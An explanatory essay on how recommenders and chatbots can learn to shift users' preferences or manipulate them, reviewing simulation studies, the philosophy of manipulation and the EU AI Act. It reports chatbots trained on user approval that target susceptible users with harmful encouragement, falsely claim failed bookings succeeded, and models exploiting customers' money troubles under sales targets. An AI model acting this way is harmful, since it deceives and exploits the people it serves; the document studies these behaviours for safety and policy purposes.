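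The hardest case is someone who knowingly asks for a companion that always agrees with her and, a year later, no longer wants friends who argue with her. She may say she is content, and that answer would be enough under Arrington's defence of advertising. But the companion may have helped form the preferences she now uses to judge it.

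## Systems rewarded for changing what people want

A *preference shift* is a lasting change in what a person wants. An AI companion may cause one in its user by accident, but some systems earn more reward after their users' preferences shift, and training can teach such a system to cause the shift. Whether a system gains from a shift depends largely on its optimisation horizon, which is how far ahead it counts reward.

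Suppose a video service can show Omar two items. Each time he sees item A, he clicks with probability 0.5. The first time he sees item B, he clicks with probability 0.3, but once he has seen it, the probability rises to 0.9.

| | First showing | Second showing | Third showing | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Item B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

A system that counts only the next click shows A, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A system that counts three clicks shows B, because it loses 0.2 of a click at the start but gains 0.4 on each later showing.

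B wins even over a horizon of two steps, by 1.2 to 1.0. Engineers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Over three steps, B wins if the factor is above about 0.37.

The numbers don't show whether B is a chess series Omar is glad to have found, a soap opera he opens out of habit, or a betting channel he can't leave alone. Similarly, the bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues studied may have revealed a taste or created one, and the system earns the same reward in either case.

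### Two routes to a reward

A *causal influence diagram* shows how a system's decisions can affect its reward. Squares stand for decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a decision means that the system has that information when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing affects another.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw such a diagram for a media recommender. In Omar's case, the square is today's choice of video. One circle is the record of his clicks, and the diamond is the reward the service calculates from it. A second circle is his actual interests, which affect his clicks but are not in the record.

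Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students, Alice and Bob, to explain why the second circle is necessary. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to read a fourth article, about national politics.

Two routes now lead from the square to a diamond:

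- today's video → click record → reward
- today's video → Omar's later interests → later click record → later reward

The designers want the system to use the first route. The second runs through Omar. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on anything that lies on a route from one of its decisions to its reward, because it can affect the reward by affecting that thing. The diagram shows that the time horizon matters, because the second route ends at a later reward, which a system that counts only the next click ignores. It doesn't show which changes in Omar would increase the reward, or whether any would.

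A system can have an incentive without acting on it. To test whether a system acts on the incentive, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing it with the system that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's interests. In that world, Omar's chance of clicking B would stay at 0.3, and the three-step system would show A. It actually shows B, so it is exploiting its influence on him. Researchers can run this comparison in a simulation but not on real people, because they can't stop the videos from affecting them.

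### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises a user's chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers trained the recommender by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and learns which sequences earn the most reward.

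With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and then left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Opposing articles had no effect on centrists, so it showed them what they liked. The same pattern appeared with users it had not been trained on.

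This can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles push a strong-left user as far left as possible. The system loses about 2.4 clicks by showing them, because each has a 10% chance of a click, compared with 40% for a left-wing article. The next fifteen left-wing articles then earn 11.25 clicks instead of 6.

A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward and also polarised users a little by chance. The tampering therefore added little reward, but repeated training kept producing it. The researchers had written the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a learner can find and use such an effect, not that real readers respond this way.

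A short horizon may not prevent this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested agents in a game where cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that counts only present reward should never cooperate, and agents with ordinary training almost never did. Many agents did cooperate when the researchers added an outer training loop, which ran many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them, although no individual agent counted future reward.

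Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose readers become more interested in whatever topic it puts first. The service can improve its predictions by learning about its readers, by changing their interests, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

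Companies already have something like an outer loop. *Recommendations are a game*, published in the Interconnects newsletter in 2020, points out that teams of engineers repeatedly update recommenders using data on how people responded. If they keep whichever version retains the most users after three months, they could unintentionally select for one that shifts users' preferences.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it was released. They trained a model on past choices to infer what users wanted at each moment, then used it to simulate how those preferences would change under a new recommender. They tested the method on simulated users and deliberately made some preferences earn the recommender more reward than others.

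Each recommender received three scores. The first was based on the preferences people had at the time, the second on the preferences they started with, and the third on their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
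| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender did best by the standard companies normally use, but its choices had no value when judged by what its users had wanted at the start.

### What is known about deployed recommenders

Companies are optimising recommenders over longer periods. *RecoMind* (2025) reports growing interest in optimising for whole sessions and repeat visits instead of single clicks, though it calls the switch to reinforcement learning costly and risky. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender that uses early signs of continued interest as a proxy for whether people will keep coming back. In long online tests, it increased both engagement and retention.

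Reinforcement learning can have a short horizon. The Kuaishou system described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* learns by reinforcement from real users' responses, and its reward depends mostly on how long people play each video. This training raised time in the app by about 0.3%.

These tests measured engagement, not whether people's wants changed. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative preference change happens in practice. The experiments on real feeds have since found changes in people's opinions and in the accounts they follow, but they don't show that any system chose posts because they would cause those changes. Deployed systems have an incentive to change what people want, and some optimize over a long enough period to benefit from doing so, but the evidence that they act on this incentive comes from simulations.

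On the six measures, the simulated recommenders would score high on hiddenness, conflict of interest and depth of change, and low on pressure. The strategy is hidden because each recommendation looks ordinary and the pattern is visible only across the whole sequence. Damage to reasoning is moderate, because a user who sees the other side only when it will harden her views gets a distorted picture of that side. Use of individual weakness is also moderate for a recommender that first works out each user's politics, and it can be much higher for a chatbot.

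### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some rated it higher when it encouraged them to give in. The chatbot, a small version of Meta's freely available Llama model that had already had safety training, learned within a few rounds to encourage these users.

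The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background often implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned to target them even without that hint.

An example with invented figures shows why training would lead a model to single out such a small group. Suppose that susceptible users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and candid advice 20% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and candid advice 80% of the time. In 1,000 conversations, 20 of them with susceptible users, a model that is candid with everyone gets 788 thumbs-ups, and a model that encourages everyone gets 116. A model that encourages only the susceptible users gets the most, 802. That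 is only 14 more than the candid model gets, so the difference would barely show in an average over all users.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, although it improved scores on the safety tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but it backfired when the chatbot booked travel. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

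The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. These conversations had only one or two exchanges, so the effect didn't require a long horizon or a lasting change in anyone's preferences. Training over as many as ten steps added little harm, probably because that training was unstable.

The main limitation of the Williams study is that every user was simulated. Williams and colleagues pointed to human evidence from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. That evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (Carroll also worked on the Williams study) re-examined it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that in a task that asked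 questions about stories, the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the experiments, without its human judges, and they accept that training on users' approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded it for answers likely to receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot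 became more "bubbly", and heavy optimisation could make it repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Justified refusals also sometimes scored lower. This confirms that a model can learn to game real users' approval, but an effusive goodbye is far milder than encouraging drug use, and the model doesn't need to find susceptible people to produce one.

Models can already exploit a weakness that someone reveals when a company gives them a sales target. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models secret sales targets in simulated customer chats. In one chat, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a target, the model always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it cited her tight budget as a reason to take it. Twelve models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way, while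 OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly pursued its targets. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment doesn't show that training on approval would teach them to exploit weaknesses.

### Three remedies and their weaknesses

**Shortening the horizon** so that a system counts only the next click means it gains nothing from changing what Omar wants later, but it can still change him by accident. If it shows him B once while exploring, his chance of clicking B becomes 0.9, so the system will keep showing it. The short-horizon recommender in Carroll's simulation also moved users away from their starting preferences, though less than the long-horizon one did.

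An outer training loop can also bring back the incentive to change what people want. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not on the simulated news service. A short horizon also has a drawback, since a language app that counted only today's enjoyment might never teach any grammar.

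**One approach is to train the system to ignore its effects on the user.** In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by Farquhar and others in which designers choose a "delicate state", such as a person's beliefs or moods, that the system should have no incentive to change. One way to remove that incentive is to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original tastes, whatever the user actually clicks. Omar's service would then credit B with 0.3 every time and keep showing A.

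A fixed model of a user's interests goes out of date when those interests change for reasons other than the system's influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that if a user becomes interested in politics through a friend, the service would keep withholding political articles. Updating the model from new clicks would solve that problem, but those clicks would partly reflect the system's own influence. Removing the system's incentive to change users also does not give it an incentive to avoid changing them.

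Designers can penalise a system for departures from what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues used the random recommender to approximate having no recommender, but few people would watch random videos if a service closed. The penalty also discourages good changes along with bad ones. If Omar would never have found chess in a random feed, his new enthusiasm counts against the service. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which gives companies a reason to avoid it. The penalised recommender did best on the other two scores, but it had trained on those scores, so its success doesn't show that they were the right ones.

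People can protect themselves to some extent. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions this leaves them better off, even though they see less that interests them, but they have to know that their opinions are drifting.

### Whose wishes count after a change

All the remedies need a standard for judging a person whose wants have changed. In Carroll's simulation, the long-horizon recommender came out best or worst depending on the standard.

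Suppose Inês downloads an app to learn some Portuguese for a holiday and ends up spending her evenings reading Brazilian novels, while Tom opens a betting app because he is bored and ends up wanting to bet every night. Both say they are happy with how they spend their time.

If we judge the apps by what Inês and Tom wanted beforehand, both apps did something wrong, because Inês had no interest in novels and Tom had none in betting. This standard protects people from having their wishes overwritten, but it also counts almost any education as harm. Carroll and colleagues call it "very crude" and don't want a recommender that tries to keep people as they are.

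If we judge by their later wishes, both apps did well. This standard respects the people who now have to live with the result, and it is close to Arrington's defence of advertising. But it also justifies any change that is thorough enough. An app that tried to turn Tom into a gambler would be faulted if it half succeeded and left him with regrets, but not if it succeeded completely.

The third option is to ask what they would want under better conditions. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user who could take in everything available and had full control over how her preferences developed. She might well approve of the novels and reject the betting. But nobody can observe her, so someone has to guess what she would choose. Most of us already think betting is bad for Tom, so we would guess that she rejects it. Tom could reply that he knows the odds and enjoys the game.

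Consent can partly solve this problem. Inês asked an app to change her, at least a little, while Tom didn't. Asking people in advance lets them decide whether a system may change them, without holding them to their earlier tastes. But their consent doesn't cover changes that nobody foresaw, such as the novels, which Inês never agreed to.

Carroll and colleagues hedge by giving equal weight to current, starting and "natural" preferences. Choosing equal weights is still a moral judgement, and so is leaving preference shifts out of the reward, which gives them a weight of zero.

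## Where harm begins

Deciding which of Tom's wishes count is part of the larger question of when influence becomes objectionable. It might become so when it damages people's interests, subverts their reasoning, exploits a weakness, or gives a few companies power over a population.

In the narrow sense, influence harms people if it leaves them worse off. "Harm" can also mean *wronging* people, which is treating them in a way they can justly complain about, whether or not they end up worse off. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary may do no damage, but the friend can still justly complain.

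### Damage to a person's interests

The simplest argument considers only results:

1. Influence is objectionable only if it harms the person influenced.
2. Influence harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
3. So influence that leaves a person no worse off is not objectionable.

This explains why an advertisement that costs a man his savings is worse than one that makes him switch shampoo. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, banning some manipulative systems only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

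Manipulation can benefit the person it targets. Suppose that, to get Rosa to have her blood pressure checked, her health app tells her, falsely, that a woman her age in her street has just died of a stroke. Rosa rushes to the doctor, who finds a dangerous condition in time. She is much better off, but she can still object to the lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who agree that well-meant nudges help still argue about whether they are wrongfully manipulative. It finds that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

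A defender could reply that being deceived is itself a setback to Rosa's interests. That gives the right verdict, but it makes her health irrelevant to whether the app wronged her, so results no longer decide the matter. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues instead that manipulation is never wrong as such, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. Rosa's complaint would then be that the app lied to her. It is harder to say which right a guilt trip infringes when every statement in it is true.

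Harm isn't enough to make influence objectionable, either. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) imagine someone who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The meal harms the child, but the persuader may have done nothing wrong.

### Subverted reasoning

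El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, distinguish two kinds of harm. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows from a changed belief or act. *Process harm* is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, whatever follows. All four combinations are possible:

| | No outcome harm | Outcome harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion (no process harm) | Good reasons persuade a man to exercise, and he gets fitter | Good reasons persuade a man to eat more healthily, and he develops an eating disorder |
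| Manipulation (process harm) | A false story frightens Rosa into a check-up she needed | A chatbot manipulates a user into believing he has no friends, and he harms himself |

The argument for treating process harm as the starting point is:

1. People are entitled to make up their minds by their own reasoning.
2. Manipulation subverts that reasoning.
3. So manipulation wrongs people even if it leaves them better off.

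The philosopher Claudia Mills explains that manipulation is insulting because the manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it works.

Companies also have practical reasons to look at how a model influences people. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, and a developer can't foresee every case. But it can check before release whether the model uses guilt or false urgency. El-Sayed and colleagues add that manipulated people are more likely to choose badly. Even so, counting manipulative cues can't replace measuring outcomes, since Akbulut and colleagues later found that more cues often made no difference to how many people changed their minds.

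The Stanford Encyclopedia's hardest case for this view is about Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to be protecting her decision rather than overriding it, so one could deny that he wrongs her at all. Or one could say that he interferes with her reasoning for an evening to protect a more important choice, which would explain why helping her honestly would have been better.

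On that second reading, manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. For example, an interrogator would be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Some philosophers go further and think that in certain settings, such as bluffing in a game, manipulation isn't wrong at all.

Irving's defence depends on Tonya having already made up her mind. If a man who has given up gambling installed an app that pesters him whenever he walks towards a betting shop, its makers could use the same defence, but a betting company that pesters him to come back could not.

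The other difficulty is that, if the argument holds, too much ordinary behavior is wrong. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, in which people try to seem more charming and less anxious than they are. She also argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so their autonomy is intact.

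Her second point is weaker, because someone with false beliefs still chooses, but is less able to get what they are aiming for. The courtship example is harder to answer. Defenders can say that lovers would agree to this sort of influence, but that makes the test whether people would accept the influence rather than whether it bypasses their reasoning. Two people on a date know roughly what is going on, and each can do it to the other. Neither is true of someone scrolling through a feed. How much else the argument condemns depends on the disputed definition of manipulation, since a broad definition would require a chatbot to give up most ordinary tact.

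### Exploited weakness

A narrower view leaves courtship and most advertising alone:

1. It is wrong to knowingly use a person's weakness against her.
2. Some learning systems find people's weaknesses and use them to sell things or hold attention.
3. So these systems wrong people when they act on a weakness.

This fits the insecure teenager who sees cosmetics advertisements after a bad evening. The words "against her" are essential, because knowing a person's weakness can also make it easier to help her. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself. A chatbot that knows a user has had burnout can give her good reasons to take a break. Harm begins when a chatbot uses what it knows about an anxious user to frighten him.

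The obvious objection is that everyone is weak at some time. Age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and even the timing of a message all affect how easily people are persuaded. A surgeon may know little about mortgages and be tired when she chooses one. If all of these count as weaknesses, nearly every successful sale exploits one. Benn and Lazar similarly argue that advertising has always used people's biases, so targeted messages are not very different from other advertising.

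One reply is to count only severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues found signs of it in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, so a rule for such cases would affect a small share of conversations but a large number of people. The rule would not protect people with less serious weaknesses, such as the tired surgeon.

Another reply is to ask whether the system gains because the weakness makes the person choose badly. Before payday, a man may click on a loan advertisement because he needs a loan and the terms are fair. But if he clicks because panic stops him from reading the terms, the lender profits from his panic. This is a better test than asking whether he is vulnerable, but it requires a judgement about which choices are bad for him, so the exploitation view relies partly on people's interests. It is also unclear who "knowingly" uses the weakness when a model has learned the pattern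 and nobody at the company has noticed. The most defensible answer is probably that the company should look for such patterns, because only the company can search its data.

Concern about people's weaknesses can also become condescending. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a complaint by Sarah Skwire, who suspected that two economists called various sales practices manipulative because they found the customers' choices too irrational to be genuine. A charge of manipulation can then become a reason to overrule people, especially those with little influence.

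People with little power also manipulate others, as prisoners do with guards and children do with parents, often because they have no other way to get what they want. Most of us would judge a prisoner who flatters a guard less harshly than a guard who exploits a prisoner's fears, although both may subvert someone's reasoning. Part of the objection to manipulation therefore seems to be about who has power over whom.

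### Power over a population

Benn and Lazar think this is the main objection to what they call *automated influence*, the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with attempts to change their behaviour. They distinguish *interactional* objections, which concern what a system does to an individual, from *structural* ones, which concern how it distributes power, knowledge and resources across a society. Their case can be set out as follows:

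1. In most single interactions, automated influence is unlikely to change what a person does, and little is at stake if it does.
2. So most people have only a weak complaint about any one interaction.
3. The same systems give a few companies great power over whole populations.
4. Power of that kind needs a justification that users' individual consent cannot supply.
5. So the most serious objection is to the power, not to the single interactions.

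In support of the fourth premise, Benn and Lazar conclude that clicking "I agree" doesn't justify much when users have so little real choice. A woman who dislikes profiling can use a service and share her data freely, use it and share as little as possible, or stay away. But a model may need training data from only a fifth of users before it can infer sensitive facts about the rest from the little they can't avoid revealing. Once enough other people have shared their data, she gains almost nothing by holding hers back. Her only real alternative is to stay off the internet, which few people can realistically do.

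Benn and Lazar's second premise is more doubtful. They argue that manipulation is a less serious wrong when it had little chance of success, even if it happens to succeed. Suppose a trick is certain to work on Ann, while a weak message goes to 25 people and works only on Bill. If Bill's complaint is as serious as Ann's, and a failed attempt is nearly as bad as a successful one with the same odds, then the 24 people who ignored the message have nearly as serious a complaint as Ann. That is hard to believe, so Benn and Lazar conclude that Bill's complaint is weaker than Ann's.

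But Bill may have lost just as much as Ann. Benn and Lazar accept that the effect on his autonomy is the same, and claim only that the sender showed him less disrespect. Even this is questionable when the sender is a large company. If a message works on one person in 19,000, as the beauty advertisements matched to personality did, a company that sends it to ten million people can expect to change about 500 decisions, even though it doesn't know whose.

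Benn and Lazar think that people whose view of the world has been badly distorted by recommenders and targeted advertising have suffered a grave form of manipulation, and so have a serious individual complaint. The structural objection is best understood as adding to such complaints, not replacing them.

### How small effects add up

Benn and Lazar use the term *stochastic manipulation* for influence that probably won't change any given person's behaviour but does change a group's. A shift of half a percentage point among 100 million people changes 500,000 decisions.

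None of those people could show an injury. Suppose 40 million of them would have voted for a candidate anyway, and the system adds 500,000 more. The chance that the system changed what any one of the candidate's voters did is about 1.2% (0.5 ÷ 40.5), so nearly all of them would be right to say that it hadn't affected their vote.

Facebook has produced effects of this kind with a harmless message. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond et al., 2017) describes an experiment on the day of the 2012 US presidential election. Most adult American users were assigned to see a banner that reminded them to vote and let them tell friends they had voted, along with posts about friends who had used it. A randomly chosen 1% were assigned to see neither. The researchers matched about 15 million users to public voting records. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, they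 found that turnout was 0.24 percentage points higher among users assigned both than among those assigned neither.

That group included 14.5 million people, from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters. Scaling up to the whole country gives 14.5 million ÷ 0.4 × 0.0024, or about 90,000 extra voters, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11,000 to 160,000. The banner also seemed to affect users' close friends, and Jones and colleagues estimate that this added another 180,000 voters.

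A reminder to vote harms nobody, and the experiment did not choose people by party. But a platform that reminded only one candidate's likely supporters could change the result of a close election without sending anyone a misleading message.

These cases are a problem for the view that harm begins with damage to a person's interests. Adding up small losses solves the problem in some of them. If an app keeps 100 million people awake for five minutes longer than they wanted, together they lose more than eight million hours, even though each person's loss is too small to complain about.

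The election is harder to reconcile with the interests view. People whose votes changed may be no worse off than anyone else, and the consequences also fall on people who have never used the platform. The argument's first premise, which concerns only the person influenced, must therefore be dropped. If the winner governs well, perhaps nobody is worse off, but Benn and Lazar would still object because a few people had the means to sway the result. A defender of the interests view can agree with them only by treating life under such power as a harm in itself.

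The structural argument also has limits. Rival campaigns can use the same tools, and their effects may partly cancel out. The argument is also little help to an engineer deciding whether a companion may beg a user to stay. Benn and Lazar add that even ineffective attempts at influence do damage if citizens believe they work, because citizens stop trusting that their opponents think for themselves. If so, critics who exaggerate these systems' power add to the damage.

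Small effects can also build up in one person's life. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a person who acts on a distorted belief may end up in circumstances that reflect it. For example, a woman who drops a friend because a chatbot called him toxic has one fewer person to tell her that the chatbot was wrong.

### The argument from small steps

A defender of the strongest systems could use small differences in another way:

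1. A service may recommend a film that someone will probably like.
2. If a practice is permissible, so is any practice that influences people only slightly more strongly.
3. A series of slight increases leads from recommending films to training a system to change what people want.
4. So training a system to change what people want is permissible.

The question of where harm begins is a version of an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so if you remove grains one at a time, it seems that the last grain must still be a heap.

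The same reasoning works backwards from the claim that nobody may train an app to turn bored people into gamblers. If any influence slightly weaker than an impermissible one is also impermissible, we eventually conclude that nobody may recommend a film. Anyone who thinks it is permissible to recommend a film but not to train the app must therefore accept that a slight difference in strength can sometimes change whether an influence is permissible.

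We can reject it without finding the exact step at which influence becomes wrong. On Cohen's account, manipulation has clear cases but no sharp boundary, just as a five-year-old is plainly a child even though no single birthday turns a child into an adult.

People can agree on a precise line when they need one. Many countries treat people as adults at 18, although someone a day younger is no less mature, because some age limit is needed even if the exact age is arbitrary. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Little Brother Is Watching You*, accept that such lines sometimes hold, but warn that they are harder to defend because the cases on either side look so alike. Lines are even harder to draw where nothing can be measured. A butter knife is similar to a steak knife, a steak knife to a dagger, and a dagger to a sword, but the four can't be placed on a single scale. A regulator could limit how many notifications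 an app sends in a day, but it would be harder to limit how much they play on loneliness.

Some steps also introduce something new. When a chatbot that has given six true facts in favour of a tram line invents a seventh, it begins to deceive people instead of just giving them more information. The third premise obscures such changes because it describes influence only by its strength. A system that moves from recommending films to timing cosmetics advertisements for a person's bad evenings may barely change the pressure on that person while making much more use of their weaknesses.

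Persuasion and manipulation are easier to tell apart in individual tactics than in whole products. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. We can object to the shaming without deciding whether the coach is, overall, a persuader or a manipulator.

### Whether one step leads to another

People who warn of a slippery slope often mean that permitting one practice makes a worse one more likely, whether or not the two are morally alike. Rizzo and Whitman, writing about government nudges, stress that such a claim concerns probability, not inevitability, and that it needs a mechanism. Promising to refuse the next step doesn't answer the claim, because different politicians or managers may be in charge by then.

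*The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes one possible mechanism. A total ban on handguns may look extreme while all handguns are legal, but moderate once small, cheap ones are banned, because it then sits between the existing law and a ban on all firearms. Similarly, users who are used to advertisements below a chatbot's answers might see advertisements inside the answers as a modest change.

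In a debate described in Overcoming Bias' *Paternalism Is Hard*, Richard Thaler replied to Whitman that nudging does not lead down a slippery slope.

The order of events doesn't show that one step led to the next. OpenAI first put advertisements in ChatGPT, then tested ones that appear while users wait for an answer. The first step may have made the second easier, or the company may have planned both from the start. A rising trend doesn't show its cause either. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations on which users had given feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell why. The models may have changed, or the kinds of people who gave feedback, or how much users trusted AI.

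Better evidence would come from comparing companies or countries that allowed the first step, including those where nothing worse followed, with similar ones that didn't. Researchers could also test the mechanism directly by giving some people a chatbot with labelled advertisements for several months, then checking whether they mind unlabelled ones less than other people do. They might mind them more, since people who have learned to look for the label may be quicker to object when it disappears.

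## Where law draws the line

Companies need to know in advance what could get them fined, so the law needs a clearer line than morality does. The European Union has several overlapping sets of rules on manipulation by software. The United States relies mainly on general consumer law, state statutes and lawsuits, while China regulates recommendation algorithms directly.

### The AI Act's two bans

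Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act bans two kinds of manipulative system. The bans have applied since February 2025, and breaking them can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A system has to meet every condition in a column to fall under that ban:

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
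| Distortion of behaviour | Material, as either the aim or the effect | The same |
| Impaired decision | The person is appreciably less able to decide in an informed way, and so makes a choice they would not otherwise have made | No separate condition |
| Harm | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give examples. One is an image that flashes past too quickly for people to notice. Another is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone.

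Under the Commission's guidelines, a system can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody meant it to be. It can qualify if it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's feedback, as the simulated therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study did. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could read the word more narrowly.

The ban applies only when a system distorts behaviour and impairs decisions, so it excludes ordinary persuasion. The guidelines treat a recommender as lawful persuasion if it works transparently and follows preferences that users can control. The ban's two conditions also make small effects hard to prosecute, since nobody can tell whose decision changed. But the ban also covers distorting a group's behaviour, so a regulator might be able to rely on an experiment that shows the average effect.

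Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it lasts. The ban covers a wellness chatbot that pushes users to exercise dangerously, for example without rest or water. It does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because that is unlikely to cause significant harm. A music service that infers listeners' moods and plays songs to match is also lawful, at least if it avoids playing them too many depressing songs.

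Rosa's health app invented a neighbour's stroke to get her to a doctor. Oddly, Article 5(1)(a) wouldn't cover this lie, because Rosa ended up healthier and so the harm condition isn't met. Other laws on misleading people might cover it.

Article 5(1)(b) protects fewer people but requires less proof, since nobody has to show that the person's decision was uninformed. The guidelines' examples include a game that tracks how each child plays and times its rewards to keep the child playing compulsively, and an algorithm that targets predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as an economic situation, but loneliness doesn't qualify because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits a user's loneliness would therefore be covered by the ban only if it met all the conditions of Article 5(1)(a), and a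 plea that delays her bedtime by a minute probably wouldn't cause enough harm to meet them.

### Manipulation as a risk of the model itself

Article 5 of the AI Act covers particular systems and uses. Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which their makers release before anyone knows all their uses. Companies can show that they comply with the rules for these models by following the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

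The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It describes the risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect are particular concerns.

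A signatory has to test its model for this risk, compare the results with criteria it set in advance, and add safeguards if the risk is too high. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro provide the kind of evidence this assessment needs. The assessment's outcome can depend on whether the company's criteria count the manipulative cues a model uses or the people whose minds it changes.

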